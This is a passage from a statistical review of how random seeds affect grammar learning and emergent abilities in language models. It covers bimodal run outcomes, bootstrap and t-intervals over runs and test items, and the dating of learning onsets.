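The reported averages are harder to reconcile with the histograms. Zhao and colleagues write that mean accuracy jumps from near 0% to 80% once a tenth of the copied statements are centre-embedded. That mean would require a very uneven split between the two groups of runs. If the lower group is at 0%, at least 64 of the 80 runs must be in the upper group, or about 71 if the upper group averages 90%.

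A histogram for one of the two mixtures richest in centre-embedded sentences shows a mean of 68.8%, which is what 55 runs at 100% and 25 at 0% would give. That would be lower than the mean at the 10% mixture, although Zhao and colleagues say that more centre-embedded sentences make the hierarchical rule more likely. This may be because the 80% is really a median, since their plot shows both means and medians. A median lies in the upper group as soon as more than half the runs do, so it can jump when only a few runs switch groups.

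This shows that the mean gives little information about the clusters, though it doesn't cast doubt on them. If 56 of 80 six-layer runs scored 100% and the other 24 scored 0%, their mean would be 70%, the same as for the three-layer models. Someone comparing only the means would conclude that doubling the depth had no effect.

### Runs that waver between rules

Final scores also don't show how accuracy changed during training. Qin and colleagues tested their runs every 2,000 steps for 300,000 steps. All runs soon reached perfect accuracy on the ambiguous questions and stayed there, but in some runs, accuracy on the test questions repeatedly swung between high and low.

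They measured this with *total variation*, the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next:

$$TV=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big|\mathrm{acc}_t-\mathrm{acc}_{t-1}\big|$$

$T$ is the set of checkpoints. If a run's accuracy rises from 0% to 100% without falling, its changes add up to 100 points, whether it rises in one jump or in many small steps. Averaged over 150 intervals, this gives a total variation of about 0.7 points. A run that crosses the whole range ten times has a total variation of 6.7 points. Total variation is therefore higher for runs that waver, but it is the same for sudden and gradual learning.

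In every data mixture, the runs with low total variation ended at 0% or 100%. The more a run fluctuated, the less consistently it applied either rule at the end. Qin and colleagues found two clear clusters only after excluding the unstable runs. Zhao and colleagues found them without excluding unstable runs, possibly because they trained for twice as many steps, which gave more runs time to settle.

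On the original version of the question data, all the runs fell to 0% on the test at about the time their training loss levelled off. Someone who tested the runs only then would have concluded that every seed had learned the linear rule, but some runs later began to improve.

Mixing the two sentence types made more runs unstable, and so did a moderate variety of sentence structures. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct grammatical structures among the centre-embedded statements. With fewer than 5, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had seen. With 5 to 20, many runs were unstable. With at least 50, training reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. So how much the seed matters depends on the training data.

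A second task in the same study is closer to the agreement tests. The models had to put sentences like "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense. The correct verb is "smiles", which agrees with the subject, but agreeing with the nearest noun gives "smile". In training, the two nouns were always both singular or both plural, so either rule gave the right verb. When only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most runs scored below chance on test sentences like the zebra example. As the share rose to 50%, most runs learned to make the verb agree with the subject.

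The Pythia runs went through a similar nearest-noun stage, but their training text contains many sentences in which the two nouns differ in number. Those sentences provide evidence against the nearest-noun rule throughout training. Qin and colleagues removed such sentences from their own training data, so their models had no direct evidence against the rule.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In an earlier paper, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) warned that models with similar scores can handle grammar very differently. In 100 separate runs, they took the same trained BERT model and trained it further on a reasoning task, which was to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer.

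All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary new examples. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs that a model would get wrong if it took the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would score 50% on these pairs.

| What the pair tests | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
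|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Noun in a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

The runs differed mainly on a few constructions. All the runs failed on passives, so a researcher who tested only passives would have concluded that the seed was unimportant.

These scores are spread out rather than split between two extremes. If every run had scored either 0% or 66% on the swapped pairs, a mean of 19% would imply a standard deviation of about 30 points, and the actual figure is little more than half that. Two broader groups may still exist, since clusters can be clearer in a model's weights than in its scores. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and others later divided the 100 runs by their accuracy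 on these shortcut tests and found that the weights of the better and worse runs lay in separate regions, with higher prediction error in between.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the results would vary even more if BERT's original training were also repeated. Their experiment couldn't test this because all 100 runs started from the same pretrained model.

### Jumps from one model size to the next

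Variation between seeds is also relevant to the dispute over emergence across model sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) stressed that nobody could have predicted emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. In their examples, accuracy stays near chance up to some critical scale and then rises sharply. For three-digit addition and subtraction, the rise came at 13 billion parameters in the GPT-3 family and at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA family.

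Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the choice of score can produce such jumps. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent. If only a perfect answer counts, accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}\approx p^{L}$$

For five tokens, accuracy rises from 3% to 17% as $p$ rises from 50% to 70%, then to 59% as $p$ reaches 90%. The model's $p$ improves by 20 points in each step, but accuracy rises three times as much in the second step as in the first.

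Multiple-choice scoring causes a different problem, because the model gets full credit as soon as the right option becomes the most probable. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under one of these two kinds of score. The jumps disappeared when they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right one.

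This criticism applies to minimal pairs, which are multiple-choice questions with two options. If the grammatical sentence's share of the pair's total probability rises from 0.48 to 0.52, accuracy on that pair goes from 0 to 1, but the Brier score improves only from 0.27 to 0.23.

Wei and colleagues had raised the problem themselves. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability of the correct answer was already improving in models whose accuracy was still near chance. But they thought that scores without partial credit were at best part of the explanation, because accuracy also jumps on many classification tasks. They also couldn't use the improving probabilities to predict when accuracy would jump. Schaeffer and colleagues don't rule out that some abilities really emerge.

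Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, review work by Du and others in which jumps on two knowledge tests remained after a switch to the Brier score. They also object to counting wrong tokens in arithmetic, one of the smoother measures that Schaeffer and colleagues used. A model that answers 2,724 instead of 9,724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. The objection seems fair for arithmetic, but it matters less for grammar, where the probability of each sentence is a natural continuous measure.

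### A smoothly changing chance of success

Zhao and colleagues propose a third explanation. Each run really does either acquire the ability or fail to, so the jump isn't an artefact of the score. But the *probability* that a run succeeds changes gradually with size. If successful runs average $\mu_s$ and failed runs average $\mu_f$, the mean over many seeds at size $N$ is

$$\text{mean}(N)=q(N)\,\mu_s(N)+\big(1-q(N)\big)\,\mu_f(N)$$

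where $q(N)$ is the probability of success. Most studies train one model per size, so they see a single draw at each size.

Suppose five model sizes have success probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. With one run at each size, there is about a 57% chance that the runs fail up to some size and succeed at every larger one. This jump would look like a threshold even though the probability of success rises steadily, and another set of five runs could easily show the jump at a different size. In about 41% of cases, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded, as if the ability had been lost with size. In the remaining 2%, all five runs would have the same outcome.

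The best evidence for this account comes from models trained on addition. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 runs at each model size on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs rose gradually, except between two layers and three, where successful runs appeared quite suddenly.

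There is still a capacity threshold below which no run can learn the task and above which some can. But this threshold may be well below the size at which most runs succeed, so a study with one run per size would probably miss it.

Similar clusters appeared in a larger model, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Training it from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so the researchers randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs stayed near 0% because they never learned to answer in the right format, while others scored 25% or more. The distribution of training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, so the split could not be seen in the loss.

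The grammar results support only part of this account. They show that runs can end with different rules, but not that the chance of learning the right one rises smoothly with size. Between three and six layers, two extreme clusters replaced one middling cluster, whereas a smooth rise would move runs gradually out of the failing group. If the mean jumps from near 0% to 80% between neighbouring data mixtures, that change isn't obviously smooth either. Results at more depths and mixtures would help show whether these changes are gradual.

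### From artificial questions to ordinary text

The question task is artificial in ways that make runs likely to learn different rules. A simple grammar generated all the sentences, the vocabulary in Qin and colleagues' version has only 72 entries, and the training questions exclude every example that would distinguish the two rules. Real text is rarely so ambiguous. Qin and colleagues mention earlier studies in which models trained first on Wikipedia or on speech to children, and then on the question task, did learn the hierarchical rule. The earlier training on ordinary text apparently made those models more likely to learn it.

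Ordinary grammar scores also vary much less between seeds. Pythia runs of the same size mostly follow similar paths, and Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld's three seeds typically differed by about one point. We should expect this if the training text has enough evidence to settle the contrasts in most BLiMP paradigms. Runs are more likely to split on rare constructions, because their training may never include the sentences that would correct a wrong rule. The two MultiBERTs that scored 84% and 68% on "never mind" may be an example, but two runs are too few to show whether scores form clusters.

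Another limitation is that Zhao and colleagues examined finished models, so their clusters don't directly show when a run learns something. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* partly addresses this. In the Pythia runs it covers, the probability of the right token usually stayed very low and then rose steeply between two neighbouring checkpoints, and runs that had begun to give the right answer kept giving it. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the gain. The tasks were things like repeating a sequence rather than grammar.

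If runs switch abruptly at different times, two clusters can appear even when every run eventually succeeds. Write $T_r$ for the step at which run $r$ switches from failure to success. The share of successful runs at step $t$ is then

$$F(t)=P(T_r\le t)$$

and the results are bimodal at any checkpoint where $F(t)$ is well away from both 0 and 1. If ten runs switch at various points between steps 600 and 2,500, they form two clusters at step 1,000 and a single one at step 3,000. To tell late runs from runs that will never succeed, we need later checkpoints. In the question task even these might not settle the matter, because the updates shrink towards the end of training, and a run stuck on the linear rule might have switched under a longer schedule.

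### How many runs it takes to find a failure

Many studies use three seeds, and if all three agree, it is tempting to conclude that the seed doesn't matter. Suppose that 70% of runs learn the right rule. The probability that three runs all have the same outcome is

$$0.7^3+0.3^3=0.343+0.027=0.37$$

More than a third of three-seed studies would therefore find no variation, and nearly all of those would report that every run succeeded.

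We can also turn the calculation round and ask how high the failure rate could be if none of $n$ runs fails. When the true failure rate is $f$ and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $f$ gives the 95% upper bound:

$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, none of which failed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
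| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 80 | 3.7% |

If all three runs of a model succeed, we still can't exclude, at 95% confidence, that most runs fail. Bringing the upper bound on the failure rate below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, more than any of the public families offers for a single model. For larger numbers of runs, the bound is approximately $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of runs.

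The bound assumes that the researchers defined failure before looking at the scores. It also applies to only one construction, model size and training set at a time. All ten Pythia-410M runs scored at least 88.5% on agreement pairs at step 2,000, but that is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% at that size and step. For a task that none of the fifty PolyPythias runs failed, pooling them would lower the bound to about 6%, but only if the failure rate were the same at every size. The rate clearly varied with size on the sequence-repetition task, where all the failures were in models with fewer than 160 million parameters.

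## Confidence intervals over seeds and over test items

The bounds on failure rates treat each run as a success or a failure. Most grammar studies instead report an average accuracy with a shaded band around it. A narrow band suggests that new runs would give similar results only if it covers variation between runs. Many bands cover variation between test sentences, between constructions, or between checkpoints of a single run, and papers don't always report which.

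### Resampling runs and sentences together

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish a trained model from the procedure that produced it. Researchers only need enough test items to measure how well one particular BERT model does on a task, but they also need several training runs to measure how well BERT training does in general. They are then estimating the average accuracy over all the runs the procedure could produce and all the items the test could contain.

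A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of an average by drawing repeatedly from the results already collected, as if these were the whole population. The *Multi-Bootstrap* of Sellam and colleagues draws both runs and items. Take three runs and four minimal pairs, with invented results in which 1 means a right answer:

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
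| Pair 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pair 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The observed average is 8 out of 12, or 67%. One round of the method goes as follows:

1. Draw three runs at random, allowing repeats. Say this gives A, A and B.
2. Draw four pairs in the same way, say 2, 3, 3 and 4.
3. Score each drawn run on the drawn pairs. Run A gets 50%, and run B gets 25%.
4. Average over the drawn runs, counting A twice. The result is 42%.

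After about 1,000 rounds, the spread of these averages estimates the uncertainty of the original 67%. Each round scores every run on the same drawn pairs, because a pair that is hard for one run tends to be hard for the others.

In a *paired* comparison, each run has a score under both conditions, for example at two checkpoints. Each round uses the same drawn runs and items for both conditions and records the difference. In an *unpaired* comparison, such as one between two architectures, the runs in one condition don't correspond to those in the other, so each round draws runs separately for each condition but uses the same items for both. This treats the seed effects in the two groups as unrelated. Sellam and colleagues consider this assumption safe because it overstates the uncertainty unless the effects are negatively correlated.

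To test for an improvement, they take the share of rounds in which the difference is negative as the p-value. One of their applications asks whether BERT benefits from two million training steps instead of one million. They had five runs with both checkpoints, trained each checkpoint further on three language tasks, and made a paired comparison:

| Task | 1 million steps | 2 million steps | Difference | p-value |
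|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 83.7% | 84.4% | +0.7 | below 0.001 |
| RTE (the same question, smaller test) | 64.4% | 65.5% | +1.1 | 0.14 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 86.1% | 86.0% | −0.1 | 0.56 |

The difference is largest on RTE, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the smaller difference on MNLI. On MNLI, the resampled averages for the two training lengths overlapped a good deal, but the differences between them were nearly always positive. A reader who only checked whether the two bands overlapped would have missed the improvement. Likewise, for two checkpoints of the same ten Pythia runs, a band around the difference is much more informative than a band around each score.

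In another application, on gender bias, resampling only the runs or only the test items gave smaller p-values than resampling both. Leaving out either source of variation makes a result look more certain than it is.

### Why more sentences can't replace more runs

Suppose we test $S$ runs on the same $N$ items. The result for run $s$ on item $i$ has four parts: the overall average, an amount by which the run is better or worse than usual, an amount by which the item is easier or harder than usual, and a remainder specific to that run on that item, which statisticians call the interaction. If runs and items are independent draws, the variance of the overall average is

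$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{SN}$$

The number of items doesn't appear in the first term. Even with infinitely many sentences, the standard error can't fall below $\sigma_{\text{seed}}/\sqrt{S}$.

Agreement between runs tells us how to divide the rest of the variance. If two runs have the same accuracy $a$ and a kappa of $\kappa$ on right and wrong answers, the item variance is about $\kappa\,a(1-a)$ and the interaction variance about $(1-\kappa)\,a(1-a)$. In the earlier example with 80% accuracy and a kappa of 0.5, both are 0.08. Adding an invented standard deviation of 3 points between runs gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

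| Runs | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

One run on 10,000 items and ten runs on 1,000 items both produce 10,000 answers, but the standard error is 3.0 for the single run and 1.3 for the ten runs. A BLiMP paradigm already has 1,000 pairs, so adding more would barely reduce the standard error of a single run. On a test with 100 items, going from three runs to ten reduces the standard error only slightly.

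Sellam and colleagues' proof for their method relies on the interaction term becoming negligible as the numbers of runs and items both grow. In this example, the term makes up about 4% of the variance with ten runs and 1,000 items, but about 20% with three runs and 100 items.

The calculation needs the item term if researchers want to make a claim about subject-verb agreement in general, as they usually do. They can leave it out if they only want to know how new runs would do on exactly these sentences.

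### Pairs from a template

The formula assumes that items are independent, but pairs generated from a template are not. BLiMP's templates reuse verbs and nouns in many pairs, so a model that hasn't learned the singular form of some verb may fail every pair containing it.

If each verb appears in $m$ pairs and the results for two pairs with the same verb have a correlation of $\rho$, the $N$ pairs contain only as much information as

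$$N_{\text{effective}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Say a paradigm has 1,000 pairs built from 50 verbs, with 20 pairs per verb and a correlation of 0.2. The effective number is 1,000 / 4.8, or about 208. Generating ten times as many pairs from the same 50 verbs would raise it only to about 245, and no number of pairs could raise it above 250. New verbs would help far more.

The agreement study by Michaelov and Arnett also reuses verbs across its test sentences, with only sixteen verbs in total. An interval that treats every sentence as independent will be too narrow. The usual remedy is to resample verbs instead of sentences, so that all the sentences with "know" are included or left out of each resample together. If nouns also recur, resampling verbs alone won't account for all the dependence.

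Runs can form clusters as well. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of their 25 BERT models five times, training it further on a particular task. When resampling, they keep all the copies of one pretrained model together, because these copies are not independent runs of the whole procedure. This matters on the sentence-pair test that McCoy and colleagues used to detect shortcuts. On its harder half, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, two copies of the same pretrained model agreed on 88.3% of the items, while copies of different pretrained models agreed on 81.9%. Accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

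McCoy and colleagues started all 100 runs from the same BERT model. A standard error computed from these runs is very small, but it applies only to further training of that one model.

### Four ways to describe the spread between runs

With one accuracy per run, we can work out an interval without resampling. Let $\bar a$ be the mean of $S$ runs and $s$ their standard deviation. Four measures of spread are in common use:

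- The *standard deviation*, $s$, describes how much individual runs differ. It doesn't shrink as researchers add runs, though they estimate it more precisely.
- The *standard error*, $s/\sqrt S$, describes how much the mean would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment with new seeds.
- The *confidence interval* is a range for the true mean. A 95% interval comes from a method that covers the true mean in 95% of repetitions.
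- The *prediction interval* is a range for the accuracy of one further run, so it has to allow for the spread between runs as well as the uncertainty of the mean.

If accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the last two are

$$\bar a\pm t_{S-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt S}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar a\pm t_{S-1}\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1S}$$

The multiplier $t_{S-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. It is close to 2 for large samples but much larger for very small ones, because a standard deviation estimated from a few runs may be far too low. The table gives the half-width of each 95% interval as a multiple of $s$:

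| Runs | Multiplier $t$ | Standard error | Confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 0.71 | 8.98 | 15.56 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.58 | 2.48 | 4.97 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 2.37 |
| 25 | 2.06 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 2.10 |
| 48 | 2.01 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 2.03 |

The confidence interval is half as wide with five runs as with three, and 42% narrower with ten than with five. After that, each extra run narrows it less. The prediction interval never gets much narrower than two standard deviations on either side of the mean, however many runs there are.

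Suppose ten runs of a model average 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is 77.9% to 82.1%, while the 95% prediction interval for an eleventh run is 72.9% to 87.1%. If the next larger model in the family has only one run, and it scores 84%, that score is outside the confidence interval but would be unremarkable for another run of the smaller model. It therefore doesn't show that larger models do better. This problem comes up often with Pythia, which has ten runs at 410 million parameters but only one on the standard corpus at 1 billion.

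Sellam and colleagues faced the same problem when comparing their runs with the original BERT, since Google released only one run. On SQuAD 2.0, a test of answering questions about a passage, they report that the new training procedure scored higher by 1.9 to 2.9 points (95% range). They advise interpreting such comparisons conservatively, because it is impossible to estimate from a single baseline model how much results vary between runs of its training procedure.

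These t-intervals cover new runs on the same test sentences, so they leave out the item term. They also work badly near 100%, where a prediction interval can include scores above 100%. If the runs fall into two clusters, as in the question-formation experiments, the interval for the mean may contain none of the runs' accuracies.

### Three runs are too few for a bootstrap

With few runs, a bootstrap does worse than a method that assumes a normal distribution. The resampled average can never fall outside the range of the observed runs, although the true mean could easily be outside it.

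With three runs there are 27 possible bootstrap draws. One picks the lowest run three times and another picks the highest run three times, each with a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%. A 95% bootstrap interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, which is less than 3.7%, so it runs from the lowest score to the highest.

We can work out how often such an interval is right. If accuracies are equally likely to fall above or below the true mean, all three runs are on the same side of it with probability

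$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^3=25\%$$

The interval misses the mean in exactly those cases, so it covers the mean 75% of the time, not 95%. If accuracies are normally distributed, the corresponding coverage is about 85% with five runs and 90% with ten. (These figures are for resampling the runs alone. Resampling items as well widens the interval, but it doesn't supply the missing information about other seeds.)

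This matters for the MNLI result, which came from five runs. If all five improved, no draw from those runs could give a negative difference, however small the improvements were. But if training length made no difference and each run were equally likely to go up or down, all five would go up with probability 1/32, or about 3%. The reported p-value of less than 0.001 therefore looks too strong as a claim about new seeds. A t-test could give a p-value below 3%, but only with an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

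Sellam and colleagues don't recommend a particular number of runs. Their theorem holds when the numbers of runs and items are "sufficiently large", and their examples use five or 25 runs. Judging from the coverage figures, a t-interval seems better for fewer than about ten runs, unless there is a clear sign of clusters.

### What published bands show

The same ten runs can produce very different bands. With a standard deviation of 3 points and a normal distribution, the half-widths are roughly:

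| Band | Half-width |
|---|---|
| One standard error | 0.9 points |
| Middle half of the runs | 2.0 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 2.1 points |
| One standard deviation | 3.0 points |
| 95% prediction interval | 7.1 points |

The widest interval is more than seven times as wide as the narrowest. The range covering the middle half of the runs and the confidence interval happen to be about equally wide here. With 40 runs, the confidence interval would be less than half as wide, while the range of the middle half would stay about the same.

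The studies of grammar learning use several of these bands, computed over different things:

| Study | Quantity plotted | Band | Computed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Wal and colleagues | Benchmark accuracy in PolyPythias | Middle half | Ten seeds |
| Fehlauer and colleagues | Similarity between Pythia runs | One sigma | Mostly not stated |
| Michaelov and Arnett | Agreement accuracy in PolyPythias | 95% confidence interval | Not stated |
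| Chen and colleagues | Attention structure and BLiMP accuracy in BERT | Error band | Items or tasks in one figure, seeds in another |
| Evanson and colleagues | Accuracy on groups of probes | One standard error | Probes in the group |
| Evanson and colleagues | Accuracy on agreement probes | One standard error | 48 seeds |

Michaelov and Arnett also draw 95% intervals in their plots of individual seeds. A plot of one run can't show variation between runs, so those intervals most likely reflect variation between test sentences. In the plots that combine ten seeds, the intervals might reflect variation between seeds, between sentences, or both.

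The most worrying possibility is that the interval pools all the answers as if they were independent. Ten runs on 100 items give 1,000 answers, and at 80% accuracy the standard error for 1,000 independent answers is 1.3 points. The table of runs and items gives 3.1 points for the same design, so the pooled interval would be less than half as wide as it should be. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, and the main agreement results are far too large for it to matter. But it could affect small differences, such as the brief reversal for "observe".

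Fehlauer and colleagues label their bands as one-sigma confidence intervals but do not say what sigma is taken over, except in one figure, where the bands show the spread across contexts, meaning different positions in the text. Measurements of similarity between runs are not independent, because each of the five runs belongs to four of the ten pairs. If the variation came entirely from some runs being less typical than others, a standard error calculated as if the pairs were independent would be half the correct size.

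The two bands from Evanson and colleagues look alike in print but measure different things. The band over probes shows how much constructions differ within a group, and adding seeds would hardly change it. The band over 48 seeds shows how precisely the study estimated the average run. The spread of individual runs is about seven times as wide as this band, since $\sqrt{48}\approx6.9$.

A band of one standard error on each side of the sample mean also covers the true mean less often when a study has fewer runs. With 48 runs, the coverage is about 68%. With three runs, as in the BERT experiments by Chen and colleagues, it would be only 58%, and the band would have to be 4.3 times as wide to reach 95%.

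### A grammar gain that depends on the seed

A 2026 experiment on pre-pretraining shows how much these choices matter for BLiMP. *Pre-pretraining* means training a new model briefly on artificial sequences, such as interleaved pairs of brackets, before training it on ordinary text. Earlier work found that this improves later learning in small models and attributed the benefit to a "grammatical prior", meaning that the model supposedly learns something about nested structure from matching brackets, which then helps it with grammar.

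Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested this explanation on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Most of their settings had one run, but they repeated one with three seeds, each setting the starting weights and the order of the text. For each seed they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without 500 steps of bracket training. The scores are averages over six checkpoints from the second half of training:

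| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP without pre-pretraining | 79.7% | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| Change in BLiMP with pre-pretraining | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Standard deviation of that change across checkpoints | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Change in average score on ten other benchmarks | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |

The ordinary models differ by 1.6 points, which is more than any of the three effects. Comparing the ordinary model from seed 1 with the pre-pretrained model from seed 3 would have shown a gain of 2.5 points, while comparing the ordinary model from seed 3 with the pre-pretrained model from seed 1 would have shown a loss of 1.9 points.

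The mean change on BLiMP is +0.2 points, and the interval around it depends heavily on the method:

| Method | 95% interval for the change in BLiMP |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap over the three seeds | −0.3 to +0.9 |
| Paired t-interval | −1.3 to +1.8 |
| Unpaired t-interval, assuming equal spread in both groups | −2.4 to +2.9 |

Pairing narrows the interval because the seeds with better ordinary models also had better pre-pretrained ones. It still runs from a loss of about one point to a gain of nearly two, so these three seeds give no evidence of a grammatical benefit but don't rule out a modest one.

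Three seeds are enough for the other benchmarks. The changes of +1.9, +1.9 and +1.7 give a paired interval of about +1.5 to +2.1, which is well above zero. The number of runs a study needs therefore depends on the size of the effect relative to the spread between runs, and that spread can differ greatly between two tests of the same models.

The standard deviations across checkpoints measure how much the comparison fluctuates within one pair of runs, not uncertainty over seeds. This fluctuation is useful to know for BLiMP. In six of twelve combinations of model size and training text, each with one pair of runs, the difference in BLiMP accuracy between the two runs at the last checkpoint had the opposite sign to the six-checkpoint average. In one of these, accuracy was 2.9 points higher at the last checkpoint but 0.3 points lower on average.

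Averaging over checkpoints removes some of this noise, but it can't correct for an unusual run. Yamaguchi and colleagues call a gain stable if its average exceeds its standard deviation across checkpoints. Only one of the twelve BLiMP comparisons shows a stable gain, a 4.1-point improvement for a 1-billion-parameter model. But the ordinary model in that comparison scored only 74.3%, three points below a model half its size trained on the same mixture of text. A control model, trained for 500 extra steps on ordinary text instead of brackets, also improved, by 3.7 points. The most likely explanation is that the ordinary run was unlucky, which can't be detected with a rule based on checkpoints.

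Results for BLiMP's twelve individual phenomena vary even more. For quantifiers, the changes with the three seeds were −8.7, +3.9 and −0.3 points. Only the paired t-interval for ellipsis excludes zero (−3.1 to −0.6 points), which would mean that pre-pretraining makes models slightly worse at it. But if the twelve phenomena were independent and there were no real effects, at least one 95% interval would still exclude zero 46% of the time.

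If the standard deviation between seeds is close to the estimate from these three, nine seeds would be enough to estimate the overall change in BLiMP to within half a point. But three seeds give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.3 to 3.8 points, and at 3.8 points even a hundred seeds would not be enough.

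## Dating an onset from several runs

A confidence interval describes accuracy at one checkpoint, but researchers usually also want to know the onset of an ability, such as the training step at which a model began to make verbs agree with their subjects. When accuracy rises by the same amount in several runs but at different steps, the estimated onset depends on whether we look at each run or at their average, and on how we define onset.

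The accuracies in this table are invented. They belong to five runs that differ only in their seed, all scored on the same paradigm.

| Run | Step 256 | Step 512 | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| B | 50% | 52% | 88% | 91% | 92% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 55% | 90% | 92% |
| D | 50% | 51% | 60% | 91% | 93% |
| E | 50% | 50% | 52% | 56% | 90% |
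| Average | 50% | 50.6% | 69% | 84% | 91.8% |

### Sudden jumps and a smooth average

Each run makes most of its gain between two neighbouring checkpoints, jumping 31 to 40 points. The average climbs over three intervals and never rises by more than 18.4 points in one interval. At step 1,000 the average is 69%, although no run scores between 60% and 88%.

Five identical runs that improved gradually could have produced exactly the same averages. A smooth average is therefore no evidence of gradual learning.

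Psychologists know this problem from experiments on people and animals. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who each went from guessing to near-perfect accuracy in a single step, but at different times. Averaging their accuracy produced a smooth curve that didn't match any individual learner's.

The usual remedy is to line the learners up at the point where each reaches a criterion before averaging. In *Slow or sudden*, Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) recommend this for studies of learning in the brain. If we line up the five runs at their first checkpoint above 75%, the jump is visible again in their average, which goes from 50.6% two checkpoints before the criterion to 54.6% one checkpoint before and 89.8% at the criterion.

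Lining runs up this way can also exaggerate a jump. By definition, the score just before the criterion is low and the score at the criterion is high, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Smith and Ell checked this with further simulations and found almost no distortion for the large jumps that people make in their tasks. On a BLiMP paradigm with 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error at 75% accuracy is 1.4 points, which is too small to produce a 35-point jump. On a test with 25 items, it is almost 9 points, so the distortion could matter.

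Averaging over examples can also hide jumps within a single run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that a model often learns different examples of the same task at different times in one run, so the study dated the onset for individual prompts.

### Intervals that include impossible scores

The 95% t-intervals for the average look odd at the two checkpoints where the runs differ most:

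| Step | Average | Standard deviation | 95% t-interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69% | 18.5 points | 46% to 92% |
| 2,000 | 84% | 15.7 points | 64.5% to 103.5% |

Runs A and B had plainly learned the contrast by step 1,000, even though the interval there includes 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. At step 2,000 the interval extends above 100%, an impossible accuracy. A t-interval assumes that the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, but here they form two clusters.

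*Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* describes the same mismatch in the learning curves of 20 subjects. The smooth average of those curves also hid the effects of breaks between sessions.

For clustered results, it is better to estimate the *share* of runs that have learned the contrast. Two of the five runs are above 75% accuracy at step 1,000, and four are above it at step 2,000. Exact binomial intervals for these shares are 5% to 85% and 28% to 99%. The intervals are very wide because there are only five runs, but they stay between 0% and 100%.

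### Four rules and their dates

We can now date the onset with four rules:

- the first checkpoint at which each run exceeds 75%
- the first checkpoint at which the average exceeds 75%
- the first checkpoint at which the 95% interval for the average lies above 50%
- the point of greatest acceleration, from the formula that Chen and colleagues applied to BERT

Since each checkpoint comes at about twice the step of the one before, I treat them as evenly spaced for the last rule.

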